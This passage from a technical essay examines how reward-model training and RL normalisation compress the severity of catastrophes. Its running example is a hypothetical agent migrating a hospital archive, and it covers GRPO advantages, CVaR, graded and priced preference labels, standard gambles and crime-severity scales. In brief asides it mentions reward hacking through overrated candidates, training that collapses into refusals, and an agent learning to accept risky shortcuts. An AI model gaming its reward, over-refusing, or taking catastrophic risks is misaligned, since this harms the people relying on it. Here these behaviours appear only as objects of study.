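| Slow and clean | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Muddled | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| Destroyed | −2.60 | −2.65 |

Making destruction 100,000 times as bad hardly changes its advantage, but it erases the differences between the other outcomes' advantages. Training then encourages the muddled move as strongly as the quick, clean one.

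Normalisation also affects which risks the agent learns to take. Suppose each group contains four quick attempts and four slow ones, and a quick attempt either succeeds or destroys the archive. If nothing goes wrong, every quick attempt gets an advantage of +1 and every slow one gets −1. If one quick attempt destroys the archive, the quick attempts average only about −0.38, because the three that succeeded still get positive advantages. A group without a disaster therefore pushes the policy towards the quick route more strongly than a group with one disaster pushes it away. If each quick attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the archive, 81 percent of groups contain no disaster.

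The next table shows the risk of destruction below which training favours the quick route.

| Treatment of the scores | If destruction scores −10 | If destruction scores −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 11 | 1 in a million |
| Clipping at −5 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Logistic function centred on the slow, clean move | 1 in 3.2 | 1 in 3.2 |
| Subtracting the group average only | 1 in 11 | 1 in a million |
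| Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation | 1 in 3.6 | 1 in 4 |

Full normalisation raises the acceptable risk from one in a million to one in four, even though the reward model scores the severity exactly right. Subtracting the average doesn't contribute to this, because it leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. *Rufus-Air*'s developers dropped the division, which also removed this obstacle to learning from large losses.

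For reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues use REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages over the whole batch. This puts all prompts in the batch on the same scale, but it still removes the size of an isolated catastrophe. In a batch of 128 answers where 127 score 0, a single bad answer gets a normalised advantage of about −11.3, however negative its score is. If that score is −1,000,000, a one-point difference between other answers in the batch shrinks to about 0.00001.

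GRPO also limits how far a round of training can usefully change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20 percent, a bad answer stops pushing down the probability of one of its tokens once that probability has fallen by 20 percent. A larger penalty might lower the probability faster, but wouldn't lower it further in that round. How thoroughly the policy unlearns a disaster then depends more on how often the disaster appears in training than on how bad it is.

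The exact scale of a reward can matter little in practice. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) tried four ways of scaling the reward for a model that writes laboratory protocols, and performance barely changed. The paper credits the structure of its reward. Multiplying every reward by the same number would also have no effect on any method that divides rewards by their standard deviation.

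### Why developers compress rewards

Large scores make training unstable. If GRPO only subtracted the average, the destroyed archive in the mixed group would get an advantage of about −875,000, whereas advantages are normally around 1. A single update of that size could ruin much of what the network had learned. A learning rate low enough to make the update safe would almost stop ordinary learning.

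Scores that reflected the full severity of a disaster would not guarantee caution either. If each quick attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster and each group contains four quick attempts, a disaster occurs in about one group in 25,000. In all the others, training favours the quick route. The average over all groups is correct, but a training run might finish before the first disaster happens. For the policy to learn from severity, a developer would need to make disasters more common in training, for instance with simulated accidents, and then correct for their exaggerated frequency.

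Compression also limits reward hacking. Sriraman and Block point out that picking the best of a very large number of candidates tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. A ceiling on scores limits how much a policy can gain from any one such error. A floor isn't needed for this, because reward hacking exploits scores that are too high.

A floor, however, limits the effect of false alarms. Suppose a reward model with the true scale mistakes 1 in 10,000 harmless deletions for the destruction of an archive. The average score of a harmless deletion would be about −100, and the agent would learn never to delete anything. Jiang and colleagues saw a milder version of this, where training with brittle or poorly calibrated rewards could collapse into refusals. If a developer extended the Gemma-based model's range downwards until massacres scored −1,000,000, pathologists would score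 nearly as badly. Extending the scale is safe only if the reward model is very good at distinguishing catastrophes from everything else, so developers who don't trust their reward models have good reason to keep the floor.

Some researchers focus training on the worst outcomes without changing the scores. One method maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies CVaR to preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF and also tries weighting the dataset's severity levels differently.

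For the hospital, CVaR can make an agent much more cautious even if destruction scores only −10. With α at 5 percent, the quick route's worst outcomes include every destroyed archive, at −10, and enough clean moves, at +1, to make up the 5 percent. If p is the chance of destruction, their average is zero when

−10 × p + (0.05 − p) × 1 = 0

which gives p = 0.05/11, or 1 in 220, compared with 1 in 11 for an ordinary average. To reach the correct limit of one in a million, the developer would have to set α to about 1 in 91,000. Nothing in the scores points to that value, and choosing it requires knowing how bad the loss of the archive is.

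In one test in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), an attack on a model succeeds if it elicits any output that scores below a fixed threshold of −7. The test therefore treats an output that scores −8 the same as one that scores −1,000,000. The Gemma-based model scores the word "pathologist" below −7, so on its scale, eliciting that word would also count as a successful attack.

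## Do graded comparisons such as "much worse" record severity?

An annotator who prefers a muddled archive to a destroyed one can also grade how strong that preference is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Three to five people graded each pair, and the researchers kept 7,118 pairs after removing outlying grades and pairs without a clear winner.

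Annotators often disagreed about the grade. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their raw agreement was 0.489. It reached 0.878 only after the researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped the pairs where annotators still disagreed.

Under the guidelines, annotators had to judge how well an answer followed instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity. The criteria did not include harm, and the dataset contains no unsafe content. In 93.4 percent of the pairs graded "much better", the strongest grade, the answers differed by 3 or 4 points on a five-point helpfulness scale. "Much better" therefore usually meant that one answer was very good and the other was nearly useless.

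According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, but treated the top two as the same and discarded the pairs with the other two.

### Putting the grade into the loss

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on a pair is log(1 + exp(−gap)). For its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, Meta subtracted a margin m that depended on the grade:

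margin loss = log( 1 + exp( −(gap − m) ) )

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A score gap of 3 on a "significantly better" pair has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05, so training keeps widening the gap. In Meta's tests, this raised accuracy on such pairs from 79.1 to 80.7 percent and left accuracy on the closest pairs almost unchanged.

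Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3:

weighted loss = m × log( 1 + exp(−gap) )

This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data.

Liu and colleagues turn the grade into a soft label, a target probability p that the first answer is better:

soft-label loss = p × log( 1 + exp(−gap) ) + (1 − p) × log( 1 + exp(gap) )

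For a soft label p, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' rewards equals log(p/(1 − p)). Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of people would prefer the answer, which gives a gap of 1.1. A soft label of this kind records expected agreement, so a comparison between two answers that differ only by an obvious typo should get a p close to 1. They also prove that, if grades match the population's preferences on average, unlimited graded labels favour the same reward model as unlimited binary labels. The grades reduce noise in a small dataset but add no information about how much worse one answer is.

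The next table shows each method's result for one pair to which every annotator gives the top grade. The penalty on large gaps is the same as before, with λ = 0.001.

| Use of the top grade | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 5.2 |
| Soft label of 95 percent | 2.9 |
| Weight of 3 | 6.2 |
| Margin of 3 | 7.8 |

These gaps differ because of numbers the developer chose, and much larger numbers wouldn't produce the true gap either. A weight of a million would raise the fitted gap only to about 18, and with a margin of a million, the penalty would stop the gap at 1,000.

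Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, adjust β for each pair instead:

loss = log( 1 + exp( −βᵢ × d ) )

Here d is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Language models rate the size of the difference between the answers and their confidence in it, both from 0 to 1, and

βᵢ = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

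The judges also put each difference into a category such as safety or style, but the category doesn't affect β. At the start of training, a pair with the highest rating has ten times as much effect on the policy as one with the lowest. But its loss saturates sooner, and once d passes about 10, the lowest-rated pair has the larger effect. To predict a 95 percent chance that the preferred answer wins, the policy must raise that answer's log-odds by 98 for the lowest-rated pair but by only 9.8 for the highest-rated one. The method therefore teaches the policy large differences sooner, but doesn't make it avoid the worse answer more thoroughly.

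The best version of the method achieved a higher length-controlled win rate than ordinary DPO with a tuned β for two of four models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. The largest gain was from 41.08 to 42.15 percent, and the largest loss from 32.57 to 31.23 percent. The test doesn't capture rare failures well, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

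In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that methods using margins, weights and soft labels modify the loss without modelling how people choose a grade. They instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, and learn the boundaries between grades from the data.

The idea has a precedent in work on ties. In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed a model in which judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, as explained in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Adding more thresholds gives more grades, such as "much worse".

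In the new framework, the reward model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores is the latent gap, so called because nobody observes it directly. The annotator perceives this gap with a random error that follows the logistic distribution. Thresholds divide the range of possible impressions into intervals, one for each label, and the annotator gives the label for the interval in which the impression falls. If F is the logistic function,

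P(label) = F(upper threshold − gap) − F(lower threshold − gap)

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 2 and 4, with matching negative thresholds for the opposite preference. These values are invented to show how the labels change with the gap.

| Latent gap | Other answer better | About the same | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
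| 0 | 38% | 24% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 19% | 46% | 27% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| 999,999 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is −log P(label), plus a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the penalty is necessary if the model can fit every label correctly, because scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor would then always reduce the loss. In one of their runs without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. The size of the learned gaps can therefore depend on the penalty strength the developer chooses.

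The method learns something about the strength of preferences. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, which has seven possible labels, it predicted the exact label 29.7 percent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 percent of the time. The researchers also trained models with margins, weights or soft labels and fitted thresholds afterwards. The best results from those models were 16.1 percent for exact labels and 48.7 percent for labels within one grade.

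Its advantage in ranking answers is less consistent. With a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, it averaged 84.3 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 80.2 percent for the margin loss. Across six combinations of two datasets and three base models, the version with symmetric thresholds had the best RewardBench average in three. Weighted losses were best in two and soft labels in one.

### Smaller errors or smaller units?

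Afsharrad and colleagues also examined the RewardBench pairs on which a model scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. The error margin is the rejected answer's score minus the chosen answer's. They compared their method with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that ignored the grades, using the same base model and dataset for both.

| | Bradley–Terry | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 433 | 282 |
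| Mean error margin | 3.827 | 0.501 |
| Largest error margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| Largest margin divided by mean | about 5 | about 5 |

Unlike the 35 percent fall in the number of errors, the 87 percent fall in the mean error margin depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every Bradley–Terry score by 0.13 would reduce the model's mean error margin to about 0.5 without correcting any errors.

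The two scales probably differ, because the threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's scores small and nothing comparable limits the other model's. In a related run on another dataset, the penalised ordinal model gave chosen answers average scores of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2, so an error of 20 would be unlikely on that scale. The last row of the table also suggests that much of the difference in error comes from scale, since the largest error is about five times the average in both models.

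The comparison would be fairer if each error margin were divided by the model's typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly, but Afsharrad and colleagues report only raw differences. They argue that smaller errors would make the reward safer for reinforcement learning. If the models' rewards differ only in scale, a developer could get the same protection from the Bradley–Terry model by raising β about 7.6 times.

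### A top grade with no upper end

Suppose annotators compare a correct answer about a drug dose with each of two bad ones. One breaks off after three words, and the other recommends a lethal dose. The correct answer is "much better" than either, so both pairs get the same label.

Ordinal regression can't separate them by that label, because the interval for "much better" has no upper threshold. The formula for the top grade reduces to

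P(much better) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(gap − top threshold) ) )

The loss on this label is Meta's margin loss, with a margin learned from the data. It keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, as the ordinary loss does on a pair that all raters rank the same way.

Grades extend the range of gaps that a developer can measure. With the top threshold at 4, a gap of 14 produces a label other than "much better" about once in 22,000 comparisons, whereas annotators would choose the worse answer only once in 1.2 million. If the threshold is known, measuring the gap with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 88,000 graded labels instead of 4.8 million binary ones. But each additional point beyond the threshold multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.7. A thousand unanimous top grades would show that the gap is at least 9.8 but would not set an upper limit.

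Adding a stronger grade, "catastrophically worse", helps only slightly in this example. If its threshold is at 7 and every annotator uses it when comparing a destroyed archive with a muddled one, the fitted gap rises from 8.7 to 11.5, with the same penalty on large gaps as before. If the muddled archive still scores −1 and a quick, clean move +1, the agent will now take the quick route at a risk of up to 1 in 13 instead of 1 in 11, while the hospital's true limit is one in a million.

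The new label shows that the loss is greater than 7. The remaining 4.5 points come from the penalty, and they would be the same for a pandemic if annotators were equally unanimous about it. Adding a higher grade would only raise the threshold above which all losses get the same label. The top severity level in safety datasets also has no upper limit, and a label avoids this problem only if annotators state an amount, such as a price or an acceptable risk.

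Even the threshold at 7 would be hard to establish, because a developer would need borderline pairs that some annotators call "much worse" and others "catastrophically worse". If annotators never disagreed about where the new grade began, widening the interval below that grade would keep improving the fit until the penalty on thresholds outweighed the gain. HelpSteer2-Preference would not help, because it contains no unsafe answers. Its annotators could also mark both answers as invalid when they were too bad to compare, and the researchers excluded those judgments.

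Where borderline pairs do exist, the distance between thresholds still depends on how consistent annotators are, as gaps on Thurstone's scale do.

A developer could bypass the thresholds and give every "catastrophically worse" pair a margin of 1,000,000. The margin would then reflect the developer's judgment of how bad the category is, while annotators would decide only which pairs belong in it. Every pair in the category would get the same margin, whether the worse outcome was losing one hospital's archive or every hospital's archive.

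### Gains among ordinary answers

Grades can make a reward model more accurate on everyday comparisons. When Wang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5 percent with the ordinary loss and 92.7 percent with the weighted one. The margin loss also averaged 91.5 percent but did better on the safety questions. Liu and colleagues found that finer grades improved accuracy both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data. They argue that this is because one label of 75 percent contains less random noise than a single yes-or-no vote from the same population.

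These tests measure ranking, which barely depends on whether the training grades are exactly right. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly shifted every training label up or down by one grade, within the limits of the scale, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original labels. A good RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how strong preferences are.

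Grades can also help with trade-offs between prompts, if annotators use them consistently. In Whitfill and Slocum's problem, the developer working with real hospital records and the one preparing a demonstration give the same binary labels. With grades, the first might call the preserved archive "much better" and the polite email "slightly better", while the second might do the reverse. The algorithm could then choose the right model for each. But if both developers called both the preserved archive and the polite email "much better", their labels would again be identical.

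## Can annotators state the size of the difference in money or in odds?

A grade such as "much worse" covers every difference above some size, but an annotator who names a price or a chance of disaster can choose any number. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to pick the better answer in each pair and type the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, priced more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that naming a price made each comparison take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. For some pairs, they gave multiples of a reference improvement instead of money. Whitfill and Slocum released the results as a dataset called CardinalPrefs.

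### From a price to a score

If the annotator would pay w for the better answer, training minimises

loss = ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − w )²

This loss is zero when the score gap equals the stated price. It widens the gap only up to that price and narrows it if it overshoots, whereas the logistic loss on a unanimous pair keeps widening the gap. If each stated price had a random error of about 50 percent, the average of 100 prices would typically be wrong by about 5 percent, whether the true gap was 5 or 1,000,000.

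Whitfill and Slocum prove that if annotators put a price on the difference between every pair of answers to every prompt, training would produce the model the developer most prefers. Their earlier theorem rules this out for binary labels. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to annotators however much they have already spent.

The squared loss is sensitive to extreme prices. If an annotator prices a pair at 1,000,000 and the model gives it a gap of 10, the squared error is about a trillion, the same as the total for a trillion pairs that are each off by 1. That pair would dominate training, and so would a pair of ordinary emails if an annotator typed too many zeros in its price by mistake.

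In their experiments, Whitfill and Slocum trained the policy directly with a variant of DPO. The variant sets a target of w/β for the rise in the preferred answer's log-odds, whereas identity preference optimization sets the same target for every pair.

### What the prices changed

On held-out pairs, the squared difference between a model's implied score gap and the stated price was 55.92 percent smaller after training on prices than after ordinary DPO. The prices therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn and that binary labels don't capture. However, only one of the two models was trained to predict prices, and the comparison doesn't test whether the prices were right.

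A more direct test compared the prices people put on single answers with their preferences between whole models. Two toy models differed on only three prompts. Annotators compared and priced the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 of these tests, training on prices favoured the preferred model 90.27 percent of the time, and training on binary labels did so 83.29 percent of the time. The two methods favoured different models in 48 tests. Of these, training on prices was correct in 44 and training on labels in 16, because both were counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent.

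Whitfill and Slocum also ran a simulation in which a reward model supplied exact score gaps for many pairs of chat answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these gaps earned 50 percent more reward on average than one trained only on which answer scored higher. It did better after 2,000 steps than the other model after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. But the labels contained no human error, and the same kind of reward model that produced them also graded the results.

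With real prices, the gains were smaller.

| Measure | Trained on binary labels | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices made the model worse on style and better on substance, the kind of trade-off prices should produce. But the figures depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the first row becomes 50.0 and 65.0 percent, and at 0.25 both methods score 34.0 percent. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results.

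### Prices for a catastrophe

CardinalPrefs contains ordinary chat. In the paper's example of a high price (6.34), someone asks about common data structures and the worse answer is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In its example of a low price (0.13), both answers explain the term "nuclear family", one more formally than the other. The high price is about 50 times the low one. After normalisation, the prices form a single peak with tails that fall away faster than the Bradley–Terry model implies. Whitfill and Slocum take the single peak as a sign that the annotators' scales combine well. Because the tails are short, a model can learn little from the dataset about gaps thousands of times larger than usual.

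Adding pairs about destroyed archives would not be enough, because annotators have limited money. Someone who would pay $20 for a quick move and has $2,000 to spare can't offer more than 100 times as much to save the archive. *The social value of a QALY* (Donaldson, Baker and colleagues, 2011) describes this ceiling in a British survey about what people would pay for better health. Some people may name the same maximum whether the gain is small or large.

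CardinalPrefs annotators never paid the amounts they stated, so they could have typed a billion dollars. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. But researchers can make that comparison only for things they can sell, which excludes outcomes such as the survival of a hospital's archive.

Normalisation causes another problem. A dollar matters more to some annotators than to others, so Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. Suppose one annotator gives 999 prices of about 1 and a price of 1,000,000 for losing the archive. The standard deviation is about 31,600, so the archive's normalised price is about 32 and the other 999 are about 0.00003. A second annotator saw only emails and gave prices with a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation leaves those prices unchanged. In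 the combined data, losing the archive is then only about 32 times as bad as a curt email that the second annotator priced at 1. If each annotator priced more emails, the archive's normalised price would rise only with the square root of the number of emails.

CardinalPrefs annotators said what a better answer was worth to them. When the loss falls on patients they'll never meet, their price may mostly measure their own generosity rather than the patients' loss, even with an unlimited budget.

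Governments deal with both problems by adding up the small amounts that everyone at risk would pay. Donaldson and colleagues use a value of £1.4 million for preventing a road death in the UK. You would get that figure if 100,000 people each paid £14 to reduce their own risk by 1 in 100,000, because together they would prevent one death on average. For the hospital, suppose 200,000 patients would each pay $5 to reduce the chance of losing the archive by 1 in 1,000. They would pay $1 million in total, which values the loss at $1 billion even though nobody pays more than $5. If a quick move saves $1,000, the loss is a million times the benefit.

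This works only if people would pay less for a smaller reduction in risk, and many wouldn't. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, cites a survey in which up to 42 percent of respondents gave the same price for two reductions of different sizes. If the patients would also pay $5 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, the same method would put the loss at $10 billion.

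### Asking for odds

The hospital's managers named their break-even probability, p, instead of a sum of money, and the loss is then (1 − p)/p. Their budget doesn't limit the answer, and they can answer on behalf of patients. Whitfill and Slocum leave this kind of question to future work.

If annotators are consistent, five yes-or-no questions are enough to find any break-even probability p between 1 in 2 and 1 in 16 million to within a factor of two. A developer might first ask an annotator whether they would accept a risk of 1 in 4,000, then raise the risk if they say yes and lower it if they say no.

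If annotators are inconsistent, the developer can still use the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the score gap between two answers with the gap in expected score between two gambles. With the true values, the quick and slow routes have almost equal expected scores at a risk of one in a million, so choices between them fall on the steepest part of the logistic curve. At that risk, 400 yes-or-no answers would measure the gap in expected score with a standard error of 0.1, and the loss with a standard error of about 10 percent. This method requires annotators to treat "one in a million" as exactly that probability.

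Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study how to infer the relative cost of two mistakes by watching decisions instead of asking questions. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who is certainly healthy, so that decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs freedom against public health. Whether to quarantine a traveller with symptoms and no test result does reveal it. They prove that the number of decisions needed is proportional to

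1 / (density of cases near the break-even probability × desired precision)

To estimate the managers' limit of one in a million to within a tenth of its value, a developer would need roughly 10 million decisions if the risks of different moves were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but about 20 if they were all below 2 in a million. Records of past decisions are therefore useful only if people often faced risks close to the limit. Laidlaw and Russell's method also requires knowing the risk in each case. In its favour, they point out that people may answer abstract questions differently from how they act.

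### Chains of gambles

Questions about one-in-a-million risks are hard to answer, so health economists often add outcomes of intermediate severity. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* explains that people struggle to weigh a symptom lasting one day against immediate death, so it compares the symptom with an intermediate illness. The hospital's managers could use the following chain of gambles, in which they lose nothing if the second or third gamble goes well.

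| Certain option | Gamble | Break-even probability | Implied loss from the gamble's bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, clean move | Quick move that may lose a day's records | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| Losing a day's records | A chance of losing a department's records | 1 in 100 | 9,900 |
| Losing a department's records | A chance of losing the whole archive | 1 in 101 | 999,900 |

The steps multiply:

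loss = (1 − p₁)/p₁ × 1/p₂ × 1/p₃

Three questions about risks near 1 percent therefore cover a millionfold difference. The ladder of pairwise comparisons needed about 910,000 rungs because its scale depended on annotators' mistakes, whereas the scale here depends on the probabilities they state.

Errors also multiply. The true loss is about 8 million if the managers should have named probabilities half as large at every step, and about 124,000 if they should have named probabilities twice as large. Independent errors would partly cancel, so three typical twofold errors would combine to a factor of about 3.3. A bias in the same direction at every step would produce the full factor of eight, and adding more managers would not reduce it.

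An eightfold error is small compared with scoring destruction at −10. If the true loss is 1,000,000 and the agent uses 125,000, it will accept quick moves with a risk of destruction of up to 1 in 125,000, and the worst of these is worth about −7 points. With a learned loss of 10, the worst quick move it accepts is worth about −90,900. Overestimating the loss does less harm, since the agent only passes up quick moves worth at most 1 point each.

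A chain can also begin with a price. *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation* (Carthy, Chilton and colleagues, 1998) combined prices with gambles to value road deaths, so that people could trade wealth against the risk of death in manageable steps. In a simple example from Donaldson and colleagues, someone would pay £1,000 to avoid a year of illness and would accept a 5 percent risk of death to avoid the same illness. Dividing £1,000 by 0.05 gives £20,000 for a year in full health.

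To train a reward model, annotators could put prices on small faults, which would place faults on different prompts on the same scale, and then use gambles to extend that scale to disasters. An annotator might price a curt email and the loss of a day's records, then answer a series of questions about gambles that connect losing a day's records to losing the whole archive. Only the small faults would be priced, so no price would approach the annotator's budget, and the email and the archive would still be measured in the same unit, as Whitfill and Slocum's theory requires.

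The Health and Safety Executive cites a comparison in which chaining gave more reliable values for adult deaths than direct pricing did. But its review of earlier studies, which used various methods, found prices for a year of life from £216 to £230,113.

### How people treat small chances

People tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, uses a formula that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to 25 people's choices about money. For a loss with probability p, the weight is

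p^0.69 / ( p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69 )^(1/0.69)

| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 119 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the choices used to fit the formula, so it is only an illustration. If the managers followed the formula, and the harm of losing the archive was a million times as large as the benefit of speed, they would name a break-even probability of about 1 in 500 million. The developer would then overestimate the loss by a factor of 500.

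Chaining doesn't help with this. Under the same formula, each hundredfold step looks like a step of about 800-fold, and three of those steps again multiply to about 500 million.

People also weigh losses more heavily than gains, by a factor of about 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. If people treat the certain option at each step as their starting point, this bias affects the answer once in a direct question and three times in a three-step chain. The inferred loss would be about 1.6 billion with the direct question and 17 billion with the chain. Oliver reports a similar pattern in health tests, where an illness often seems closer to full health when a chain replaces the worst outcome with a milder one than when people consider a direct gamble against death. The chain therefore makes death seem worse by comparison.

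A developer might try to correct the answers with these formulas. Oliver tested five such corrections on 30 people, who chose between a guaranteed number of years of life and a treatment that might give them more or fewer. Correcting only for loss aversion made the answers more consistent, but the four corrections that adjusted the probabilities did not.

Some people refuse to gamble at all, which implies an infinite loss. In Donaldson and colleagues' survey of 400 people, many would accept only tiny risks to avoid stomach or head pain, and some would accept none. Averaging everyone's implied value for a year in full health gave several million pounds, but most other ways of combining the same answers gave £18,000 to £40,000. Similarly, if nine managers of the archive name one in a million and the tenth says "never", the median loss is a million and the mean is infinite.

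Annotators have limited budgets, so the prices they state tend to understate how bad a catastrophe is. Their fear of small risks tends to make their answers about gambles overstate it. A developer who collected both kinds of answer might be able to place the loss between the two estimates, but the range could be very wide.

### Sliders, response times and agreement

Questions about gambles are demanding. Donaldson and colleagues concluded that their survey questions were feasible if trained interviewers asked them face to face in small steps, but interviewing people this way would be expensive for thousands of comparisons. Other researchers have looked for signals of preference strength that are easier to collect.

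In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues let people compare two videos of a robot serving a drink by placing a slider between them. The ends of the slider mean a strong preference, and the middle means none. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, a model trained on ten slider answers predicted people's later answers better than one trained on ten choices of "left", "right" or "about equal". Participants found the slider slightly harder to use, and they didn't rate the behaviour the robot learned from it significantly higher than the behaviour it learned from choices.

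The slider has ten steps on each side of the middle. If its end represented a destroyed archive, each step would be worth about 100,000, and every ordinary preference would round to zero. Wilde and colleagues' model instead allows people to reach the end at a smaller gap, so a slider at the end means only that the gap is at least that large, as with the top grade in the previous section.

Response times cost nothing extra to record, and people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If G is the score gap, the average decision time is

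time for a tie × tanh(G/2) / (G/2)

For large gaps G, response time shrinks in proportion to 1/G, while the rate of mistakes shrinks exponentially. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, using response times makes error grow polynomially instead of exponentially. Their experiments support this, but the response times were simulated.

If a tie takes 10 seconds to decide, a gap of 10 takes 2 seconds and a gap of 14 takes 1.4. A developer could measure that difference. The gap of 999,999 between a muddled and a destroyed archive would take 20 millionths of a second. The time people spend reading the answers and pressing a key would hide any difference between that and the decision time for a gap of 1,000.

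Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals of preference strength on real text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Their method ranks comparisons by apparent strength, within one annotator's work where possible, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps in reward. Response times didn't help, perhaps because the workers also had to explain their choices and fill in other ratings. Using workers' labels of "clear" or "slight" preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

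Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points, more than any other signal. It is also the least informative signal about how bad a catastrophe is, since workers would agree just as readily about an obvious typo.

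## How have criminology and public health measured severity?

Criminologists and epidemiologists turned people's judgments of severity into numbers long before reward models existed. Criminologists asked people to rate crimes with any number they liked. Epidemiologists, who needed to weigh illnesses against deaths, asked people which of two patients was healthier, then used a few extra questions to set the scale. A developer could add severity to ordinary preference data in much the same way.

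### Rating crimes with any number

In 1977, interviewers for the US National Survey of Crime Severity told people to score the theft of a bicycle parked on the street as 10 points, a crime that seemed twice as serious as 20, and so on. Psychologists call this method magnitude estimation. *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985) explains that the scale had no upper limit. According to *The Severity of Crime* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1984), 60,000 adults took part, and each rated 25 crimes from a list of 204.

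The researchers combined the ratings of each crime with a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratings and converts the result back. This limits the effect of an occasional huge answer. If 99 people rate a crime at 100 and one rates it at a billion, the ordinary average is about 10 million, but the geometric mean is about 117. A developer could use the same method to limit the effect of extra zeros typed by mistake in annotators' prices, although it would also reduce the influence of a lone annotator who had noticed a catastrophe that the others missed.

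Finally, the researchers divided each result by the figure for stealing $1, which they estimated from ratings of larger thefts.

| Crime | Score |
|---|---|
| Planting a bomb that kills 20 people in a public building | 72.1 |
| Intentionally injuring someone, who dies | 35.6 |
| Stealing property worth $10,000 from outside a building | 10.9 |
| Picking a pocket of $10 | 3.3 |
| Stealing $1 | 1.0 |
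| Playing truant from school | 0.2 |

The highest published score is 360 times the lowest. The lowest, for truancy, was 0.25 before rounding, so the unrounded ratio is about 290 to 1. People could have given the bombing a million points, but the geometric mean of their scores was only about 1,600.

Stolen money has an objective size, and the ratings rose far more slowly than the amount did. Wolfgang and colleagues found that the scores for thefts closely followed

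score = (dollars stolen)^0.27

On this formula, a theft has to be about 13 times as large to seem twice as serious.

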